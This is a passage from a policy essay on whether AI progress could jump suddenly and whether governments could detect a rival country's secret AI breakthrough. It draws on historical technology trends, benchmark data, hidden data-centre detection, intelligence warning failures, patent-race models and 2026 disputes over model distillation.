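Yet the group found no clear jump in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average was about $111,000 with development included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough and favours TNT, since its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, explosive power per dollar might not have looked unusual in 1945, even though a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

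*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have in mind a nuclear pile, which changes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds fuel. The jump in explosive power had a different cause. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so any working bomb was likely to beat every earlier explosive by a wide margin.

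According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939. A government that followed nuclear physics therefore had about six years' warning of the bomb, while one that followed only the performance of explosives had no warning.

### From a count of trends to a probability

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, clear jump. This figure is too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately sought technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It treats its results as a rough upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate set of 50 technologies, of which 12 had a "big" jump. Its author supposes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8 percent.

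The 32 percent is the share of trends that jumped at any point in their recorded history, which for some covers many centuries. Even an unbiased version of it would not be the chance that AGI arrives in a jump. The same data give very different numbers for other questions.

| Question | AI Impacts' figure |
|---|---|
| What share of trends ever had a large, clear jump? | 32% |
| What share of all progress came in such jumps? | 14% |
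| What share of new data points were such jumps? | 1.4% |
| How likely is such a jump in one trend in one year? | 0.1% |

One might use the last row to estimate the chance that AI will make a large jump in the next ten years, which gives about 1 percent. The second row might be a better guide to whether the final step to human-level AI will be part of a jump, and it gives 14 percent. Neither estimate uses any information about AI, and both are biased by how the trends were chosen.

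The answer also depends on how many abilities one counts. If AI has 100 skills that matter and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump every year, there would be an average of one large jump per decade. Skills do not improve independently, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a jump in some AI skill is far more likely than a jump in all of them at once.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines several reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that a developer can copy a finished AGI onto huge numbers of computers almost at once. The group answers that this is true of all software, and that a new audio player causes no upheaval because it replaces one that is only slightly worse. Fast copying would make an existing jump bigger but would not create one. This answer holds only if a slightly worse AI is already in wide use.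 The group finds none of the arguments convincing, though it regards the question as open.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent one that has almost as great an effect on the world. He reasoned that people invest in whatever is valuable. If it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was worth spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform it, since the owner would make enormous profits for those six months.

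Christiano predicted from this that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so on this view AI would already have transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrived. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

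Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of sudden AI progress, replied to the essay in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always exists, but denied that it has nearly the same effect. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't just fly slightly more slowly than their first successful aeroplane. In a nuclear pile, a reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 others and grows without limit if it leads to 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold, in which case a mediocre version might come only a month before an excellent one.

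Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about the comparison between people and chimpanzees, which Byrnes relies on too. Christiano thinks it shows little about AI, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. Engineers select for usefulness, so an AI equivalent to a chimpanzee would be useful. Yudkowsky answers that a leap like the one from chimpanzees to people is clearly possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Nobody knows whether AI research will produce a similar leap.

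Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from showing up in economic growth figures until very late. Laboratories would then have prototypes far more advanced than any product on sale, and world output would be a poor guide to what AI could do.

Yudkowsky's examples suffer from the same selection problem as AI Impacts' trends, because he chose them for being abrupt. AI Impacts' count suggests that such cases are a minority, so Christiano's argument seems the better default for technology as a whole. But it is less reassuring for a country that fears a surprise. Investment may ensure that somebody builds the slightly worse version, but not that a rival builds it or hears about it. A laboratory that kept both versions to itself could surprise everyone else even if its own progress was smooth. The argument is also weaker for uses with no market, since nobody could have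 earned six months of profits from a bomb that was half as good.

### AI's record as a whole

Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' study had a jump of ten years or more. Grace reports that chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the system that made neural networks popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition.

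On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

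By AI Impacts' method, this step was a jump of about seven months. The best score was 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later. At 8 points a year, that gain would have taken ten months instead of less than three. Given Epoch's margin of error for o1-mini, the jump could be anywhere from about two to nine months.

In its study of past technologies, AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years. The best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind the best American ones, so a seven-month jump could roughly double the American lead if it happened in the United States, or eliminate it if it happened in China. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the jumps that would matter most to the race.

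The change in the rate of progress may matter more than the jump itself. If one country gained 15 points a year while its rival kept gaining 8, the gap would grow by 14 points in two years, almost a year's progress at the faster rate. In AI Impacts' data, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

It is less clear how much reasoning models contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures and suggests that reasoning models drove it. But the April 2024 speedup came five months before anyone could use a reasoning model. Similarly, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that the faster trend in METR's measure of task length began in February or March 2024 and includes several models that did not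 reason step by step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, however, dates the change in that measure to October 2024.

Curve fitting may explain part of this conflict. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a faster rate, the best fit using two connected straight lines would put the change in rate some months earlier. Both measures also depend on which tests people happened to build, so the fact that both show progress speeding up is not quite independent confirmation.

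Since reasoning models arrived, the index has risen smoothly. From the full version of o1 in December 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than about 3 points, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate.

### Sudden gains in single skills

Scores on individual tests can rise much faster than Epoch's index. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests AI models in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 percent at first. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Over the same six months, the best score on Epoch's index rose from about 159 to 167, only slightly faster than its usual pace.

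FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction could explain the difference.

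A composite index can hide gains like these because each test counts for little. If an index were the average of 40 tests, and one score rose by 62 points while the others stayed the same, the index would rise by about 1.6 points. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but no single test can change its result much either. A government that followed only the index could miss a system that had just become excellent at breaking into computer networks, just as one that followed only explosive power per dollar could have missed the atomic bomb.

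Any single test is limited evidence of a jump. Its designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and the test tends to cover the skills that are about to improve fastest. This is the same selection problem as in AI Impacts' study. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend from which to measure a jump. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent on the same day with another, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference came entirely from the software, which suggests that a country could sometimes gain a skill suddenly without training a new model.

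A leap on a puzzle test does not necessarily bring any power, just as the Great Eastern's record size did not make the ship profitable. Rivals worry about skills with a direct use, and uneven progress could make some of these appear suddenly. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which must meet every requirement of safe driving before they can replace drivers. By then, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. But the group also argues that new technology can usually help people with part of a job before it replaces them, which spreads the gains out. This argument is good for most civilian work but less convincing for a secret military system, whose owner may prefer not to use it until it works.

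### Real jumps and poor forecasts

A government can also be surprised when nothing has jumped, because it expected too little from a steady trend. In December 2025, the record score on Epoch's index was about 155. A forecaster who assumed growth of 15 points a year would have predicted a record between 162 and 163 for June 2026, and the actual record was 162.5. Anyone surprised by the overall level of AI that June had made a poor forecast. Much of the shock over DeepSeek in January 2025 also came from poor forecasting, since its model scored 3 points below one that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

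Experts have made this mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In its survey that spring, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding, since an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The 2050 date could still be right, but experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks may well have predicted AGI too late as well.

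Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their views with a forecast. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. A commenter on the post thought this came close to a win for Yudkowsky, though it did not yet meet the terms of the bet.

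If the result counts, it favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. Someone who previously considered the two men equally reliable on the subject should now put about two-thirds of their confidence in Yudkowsky, a fairly modest change. Both thought the event unlikely, and the result does not show that AI made the kind of leap Yudkowsky has in mind. Epoch's index of mathematical ability was among the measures that began rising faster with reasoning models, so a faster but steady trend could have produced the same medal.

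A government can easily correct a poor forecast of a steady trend by following the published scores and extending the line. This would not have helped much with ARC-AGI-3, because the overall trend was almost exactly as expected and did not indicate that scores on this particular skill would rise from almost zero to 62.7 percent in six months.

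## Why a rival's breakthrough could go unseen

Published scores cover only the models that a company has released or let others test. To learn what else a rival has, a government must look for things the rival cannot easily hide, or find someone who knows the secret. Most visible signs concern computing power, so they are most useful against a rival trying to win through scale.

### What outsiders can see

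A large data centre is the easiest thing to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility can be before outsiders stop noticing it, measuring size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

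Electricity use also makes large data centres easier to find than small ones. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine one by one. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. Even a large site might stay off the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

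Sales records show who owns most chips but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. They think about a million chips may have no known owner.

Their threshold of 10,000 chips comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a government may also hide a site better than the analysis assumes, and the two researchers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that underwater data centres and training spread over many small sites would be hard to find.

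Still, a country could probably hide only a small part of the world's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that if China started diverting chips a year before signing an agreement with the United States, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world total without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The estimate is quoted in the discussion of *additional research for plan a*, and the group stresses that it remains very uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the same group's plan, report that about 99 percent of this computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones.

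Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a rival could also notice if well-known ones changed jobs or stopped publishing. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

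Silence from an American AI company would reveal much less today than it would have a few years ago, because these companies have become more secretive for commercial reasons. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings on scaling in 2022. If a Chinese laboratory that still publishes its models suddenly stopped, that would be more informative, although it too might only be protecting its business.

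### A discovery leaves few traces

Outsiders cannot observe an algorithm, a private test result or the abilities of a model that never leaves the laboratory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that two governments are therefore likely to disagree about which is ahead. A successful test inside an AI laboratory leaves nothing comparable to the fallout that allowed the United States to detect the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

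Early work on a new method can also take very little computing power. Scher cites an investigation which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents, under a thousandth of the size at which satellites reliably find a facility. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort. They are less confident that it would notice work on alternatives to current AI, the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects, because that work might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

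An idea that works on 8 chips may fail on 100,000, so a developer would eventually have to test it at scale. Scher argues that this need for large tests makes the research easier to detect. But a developer that already owns a large data centre doesn't have to build anything new to run them. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips switches to a training method that is ten times as efficient. It buys no more chips, uses the same electricity and stays in the same building. A rival that judges the company's strength by its computing power will underestimate it by a factor of ten.

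This makes the 99 percent figure less reassuring. The figure implies a limit on how much computing power a country can hide, but a country with large commercial data centres could run its most important project in one of them, where satellites can see the building. Outsiders would need an inspector or an informant inside to learn that the method had changed.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

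During 2026 OpenAI repeatedly published mathematical results from models that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recounts that in May the company announced a disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that the ten further results in that post came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which was released the following month.

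Then, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years and carried a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The work began only on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and produced a solution in 88 hours, according to company posts archived by Code Newsletter. If every agent ran throughout, that equals about 100 years of work by a single agent. OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", so its newest public model was already well behind its best internal one in the month it came out.

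Later in September, OpenAI said that the model had solved more than 100 open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results had a version that a computer could check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI began posing these problems after its models had scored close to the maximum on its existing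 mathematics tests, and that it has given no date for releasing the model.

However many of the proofs turn out to be correct, outsiders learned about the model because OpenAI chose to tell them. A company that wanted to hide such an advance could have kept quiet. For several weeks, rivals also had little way to tell whether the advance was real or exaggerated. Mathematical skill is unusually easy to demonstrate publicly, because a laboratory can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it. A skill like AI research or hacking would be much harder to demonstrate without giving away something valuable.

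Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that OpenAI's independent advisory group of mathematicians has asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers cannot use. Outsiders would learn more about the best models if laboratories responded by giving researchers access, but they would lose one of their few signs of what those models can do if laboratories just stopped publishing such results.

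Companies may have good reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that a developer can use a new system to automate its own research, away from "competitors' eyes", and expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several things that could make this secrecy hard to maintain. The company might need many customers to train its models, employees might talk, foreign spies might find out, and the demand for energy would be hard to conceal.

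The longer a secret has to be kept, the more likely it is to leak. If there is a 10 percent chance of a leak each month, the chance of at least one is 27 percent over a three-month takeoff and 72 percent over a year. A fast takeoff is therefore easier to hide than a slow one, and missing it is also more dangerous.

Beijing may also be more likely to learn of an American breakthrough than Washington would be to learn of a Chinese one. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers an assessment that American data centres are exposed to Chinese spying. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to the state and China's counterintelligence services face fewer legal limits. Chinese companies publish many of their models,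 which partly narrows the gap, but they could stop if they made a breakthrough they wanted to hide.

### What governments know about their own laboratories

A government could miss a breakthrough even at home, where it can ask developers directly. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that developers' safety policies, and much of the testing by outside organisations, concentrate on the period just before a public release. A company can use a model for its own research long before then, or never release it at all. Officials who rely on pre-release tests would learn about such a model late or not at all.

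Even officials with access need to understand what they are looking at. In testimony to Congress, the policy researcher Tim Fist called for a government team that would combine secret intelligence with information from the leading American developers and include people who had worked on frontier models. Many of those people are in their 20s, while the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, a budget of at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly.

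Such a team would help a government understand its own companies, but its experts could still misjudge a foreign one. Leading American developers knew as much about building models as anyone, but AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief's observation that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many of them, as well as senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

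Even with better detection, analysts could misinterpret what they find. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The same analysts might miss a powerful new architecture in a laboratory they were not watching.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how hard it is to avoid both errors. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is close to AGI. An indicator, such as an unusual pattern of chip purchases, fires in 70 percent of cases where the rival is close and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be:

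| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is close | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Rival is not close | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 112 alarms are true, so after an alarm the chance that the rival is close is 12.5 percent, up from 2 percent. A government that attacked after a single alarm would be wrong seven times out of eight. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to 0.7 percent, but the indicator still misses 6 of the 20 real cases.

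Analysts could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If the indicator then fired in 35 percent of true cases and 1 percent of false ones, an alarm would mean a 42 percent chance that the rival is close, but analysts would miss 13 of the 20 real cases. A better approach is to add a second indicator. If it has the original error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, two alarms together raise the chance to 50 percent. But independence is hard to achieve. A national cloud service would increase chip purchases, construction and electricity use at once, so three alarms might provide little more information than one.

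The 70 percent is also the hardest number for analysts to measure. They can estimate how often an indicator fires in ordinary times, but no country has reached AGI, so they have no true cases to count. The rate probably depends on the kind of breakthrough too. An indicator based on chips might fire 70 percent of the time when a rival is scaling up, but only 10 percent of the time when it has found a better method for the chips it already owns. The indicator also fires 10 percent of the time when nothing is happening, so an alarm would leave the chance of such a discovery at 2 percent.

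Historians of intelligence have found that warning often fails even when the evidence is good. The classic study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the book in which Schelling warned against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. In 1941 the United States was reading Japan's diplomatic messages and expected Japan to attack somewhere. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack on Pearl Harbor, from noise, the far larger amount of irrelevant or misleading evidence. The signals are easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time they were scattered among different offices, and officials tended to interpret them based on what they already expected.

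A Chinese laboratory that hires mathematicians, buys chips and stops publishing might have made a breakthrough, or it might be preparing to sell shares. Analysts who think a Chinese breakthrough is unlikely will favour the innocent explanation, and they will usually be right. Wohlstetter's problem is therefore hard to fix by telling analysts to keep an open mind. If the prior chance of a breakthrough is 2 percent, it is reasonable for a government to discount a single alarm, but a government that does so will occasionally miss a real breakthrough.

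Michael Handel, a scholar of strategic surprise, argued in *Technological Surprise in War* (1987) that a new weapon can surprise both an opponent who did not know about it and one who knew but had no countermeasure ready. So a government that learned of a rival's powerful AI, and even what it could do, would still have to develop defences in time.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr is less worried about a sudden surprise. He doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold to watch for. But he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, which would give rivals time to notice and adapt. This is plausible only if at least some of the steps are visible, but a laboratory could take them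 in private.

### Proposed indicators

In August 2026, CNAS urged the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems. Tracking inputs could reveal a build-up of chips before it produced anything, and tracking performance could reveal a better method after its developer had released a model. Neither would catch a new method that a laboratory runs on existing chips and has not released.

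AI Frontiers proposes that governments add talent, energy, new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data to the list. The last three would be much better signs of a breakthrough like DeepSeek's or the one Byrnes imagines, but they are also what a laboratory can most easily keep secret.

| What analysts would track | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
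| Chips, data centres and electricity | A large build-up | A new method on existing hardware |
| Performance thresholds | Gains in models that outsiders can test | Internal models, and skills that no test covers |
| Hiring and publication | A large new research effort | A small team, or research done by AI |
| Companies' reports on automated AI research | Faster progress at companies that report honestly | Foreign laboratories, and new methods that people discover |
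| Capability gains that known inputs cannot explain | A hidden improvement in algorithms | Models that testers cannot use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | What insiders know | A result that very few people know about or understand |

IFP proposes reports on automated research, which would give Washington earlier notice of an intelligence explosion at an American company. Scher lists 28 methods for checking compliance with a future ban on certain AI research, including a search for unexplained gains. This is the technical method best suited to detecting a breakthrough that needs little computing power, because it looks for results that are too good for the resources behind them. But Scher intends it for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and a rival hiding a breakthrough would have no reason to do so.

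That leaves human sources, who can report a new algorithm that no satellite could see. Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of intelligence as highly feasible and ready to use within a year. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for their families and rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how much risk secret AI projects pose and how governments could detect them.

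Human sources may also become scarcer as AI takes over research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, within several years. Scher also notes that these systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Where a breakthrough once took a laboratory hundreds of people, only a handful might then need to know about it.

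## Who would get there first, and how long the lead would last

A country that makes a breakthrough keeps its lead until a rival makes the same discovery or copies it. Economists have long modelled similar races between firms competing for a patent. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces these models to Loury (1979) and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). The simplest of them gives a rough idea of who would succeed first and how soon the loser would follow.

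### A race to one discovery

In the standard model, each side has a constant rate of success per year, r, which rises with its investment. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) gives the two main formulas. A side's chance of making the discovery by year t is 1 − e^(−rt), and its chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If the stronger country has a rate of 0.3 and the weaker one 0.2, their chances of success in any one year are 26 percent and 18 percent. The weaker country has a 40 percent chance of being first (0.2/(0.3 + 0.2)).

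If a country's chance of making the discovery is r per year, its average wait is 1/r years. If the stronger country wins and nothing leaks, the weaker one continues at its old rate of 0.2 per year, so the expected lead is five years. If news of the breakthrough and any leaked details raise its rate to 2 per year, the expected lead falls to six months. Actual leads would vary widely around these averages.

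| Rival's rate after the breakthrough | Average lead | Chance of a lead under 6 months | Chance of a lead over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 10% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 22% | 37% |
| 1 | 1 year | 39% | 14% |
| 2 | 6 months | 63% | 2% |

In this model, the present ranking of countries is a poor guide to who will win, since the weaker side wins two races in five. Which country wins also affects the length of the lead much less than leakage does. If nothing leaks, the lead averages five years when the stronger country wins and 3.3 years when the weaker one does, but leakage cuts the stronger country's lead to six months. Additional rivals also shorten the lead. With three rivals, each at a rate of 0.2 a year, and no leakage, the first of them would reach AGI 20 months after the winner on average.

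Which country is ahead matters much more if AGI requires many discoveries in sequence. If each country's rate of discovery stays the same at every step, the weaker country's chance of finishing first falls from 40 percent for one discovery to 19 percent for ten and about 2 percent for fifty. A win by the weaker country is therefore much more plausible if AGI depends on one insight than if it comes from a long series of small gains.

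A short lead also means the breakthrough adds less to the world. *Distributional Competition* (2026) points out that a firm in a patent race values the whole prize, while society gains only from getting the discovery sooner than it would have from a rival. If a rival would have made the discovery six months later, society's gain is having it for those six months, however much the winner spent.

### How a rival catches up

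Even if nothing leaks, the rival may make the discovery independently. The rate of 0.2 represents this possibility. The rate could be fairly high, because researchers in different countries read many of the same papers and work on similar problems.

Learning that something is possible can help a country a great deal, even if no technical details leak. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which firms do not know how hard the first stage of a project is. One firm's success helps its rival because it suggests that the stage is fairly easy. Suppose a government has not yet tried a method and thinks the method is equally likely to be easy, with a success rate of 1 per year, or hard, with a rate of 0.05 per year. Its expected wait is 10.5 years. If it learns that another country succeeded within a year of starting, the chance that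 the method is easy rises to 93 percent and the expected wait falls to about 2.4 years.

The leader may therefore prefer to say nothing. Choi's model assumes that firms automatically learn of each other's progress. The 2016 paper instead lets firms hide an early-stage success, and finds that a rival can then benefit only if the success comes soon after the race begins.

Staff who change jobs or sell what they know can tell a rival how a laboratory succeeded, as well as that it did. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A former employee can help a rival even without taking documents. If the laboratory tried a hundred approaches and one worked, knowing which one could save the rival most of the search.

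A thief could also copy the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The copy would be as capable as the original, so the leader would lose its whole lead in that model. But the thief would need chips to run it. A thief with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, roughly China's position relative to the United States, could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. The thief also couldn't fully learn from the weights how to train the next model, so the leader might soon pull ahead again.

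### Copying through a model's answers

A rival can distill a model by asking it questions, without breaking into the developer's systems. American companies and officials made several accusations of distillation in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to get around its geographic restrictions and collect ChatGPT's outputs. Fox News reports that on the same day Google described campaigns that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of similar attacks.

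A White House memorandum took up the accusation in April, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China (quoted in CNAS, 2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In September the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, published a joint advisory with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies claimed these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

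According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. This detail makes large-scale copying credible but does not show how much the copying helped. Just Security observes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain, which probably varies by skill and by the laboratory doing the copying. The word "core" is therefore harder to support than the number of tokens.

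ChinaTalk estimates that imitation of all kinds saves China about seven months. If that is right, distillation alone has shortened the American lead by less than seven months.

Distillation may not end soon. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plan to fight it will frighten Chinese laboratories. But distillation works only on a model that the rival can query, so a breakthrough that stays inside a laboratory gives the rival nothing to copy. Distillation is also better at copying a model's skills than at revealing how its developer built it. If the breakthrough is a new way of learning, a rival that copied the model's answers would get the skills it had at that moment but might still lack the method that produced them.

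A rival that wanted an unreleased model would have to recruit an insider or break in, so how fast a secret breakthrough leaked would depend mainly on the laboratory's security. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood warned that methods of taking American AI technology tend to escalate and could eventually involve substantial support from China's national security agencies.

### Secrecy and scarce chips

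Secrecy lengthens the lead by delaying the news that would help a rival catch up faster. Suppose the leader hides its breakthrough for a year. The rival's discovery rate stays at 0.2 per year until the news comes out, then rises to 2. The expected lead is about 16 months, compared with six if the news comes out at once. The year of secrecy adds less than a year to the lead because the rival may make the discovery on its own during that year.

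Secrecy also costs a company the revenue from selling access to its best model, which it could spend on chips and staff. A government could cover the loss, and investors sometimes do for years. When the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about the problem in 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

A shortage of chips can extend a lead even after a rival learns the method. If learning it takes the rival six months on average and assembling the hardware then takes another year, the expected lead is 18 months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers can use copying to bypass American export controls on chips. That concern is reasonable when it comes to the cost of training, but a country that wanted millions of AI workers would still need the chips to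 run them. Scarce chips would protect the leader much less if the breakthrough were the kind Byrnes expects, which would run on a gaming graphics card.

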